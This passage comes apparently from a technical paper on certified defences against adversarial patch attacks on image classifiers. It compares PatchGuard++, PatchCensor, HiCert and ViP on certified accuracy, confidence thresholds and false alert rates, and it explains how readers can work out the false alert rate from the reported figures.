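| Certified accuracy | PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.9 seems to cost nothing, with A = 82.5% and N = 82.4%, but it certifies only 13.7% of photographs. |
| Patch size | PatchCensor certifies 73.7% of ImageNet photographs against a 0.5% patch, but 45.6% against a 25% patch. |
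| Confidence threshold | HiCert reaches C = 82.4% and N = 61.4%, but at different thresholds, so no user can have both. |
| Total alert rate | ViP may be the cheapest policy over a wide range of attack rates, or never. |

The six figures must come from the same model, masks and test images. Readers can also use them to tell which definition of certified accuracy a paper uses. If C is higher than N, some certified images must raise an alert when they are clean. For example, HiCert at τ = 0.5 with a 2% patch on ImageNet has A = 82.5%, N = 61.4%, C = 77.9% and a total alert rate of 34.9%. Readers can calculate the false alert rate from A and N. If they can also estimate how much each check and each missed attack would cost, they can judge whether the gains justify the false alerts.
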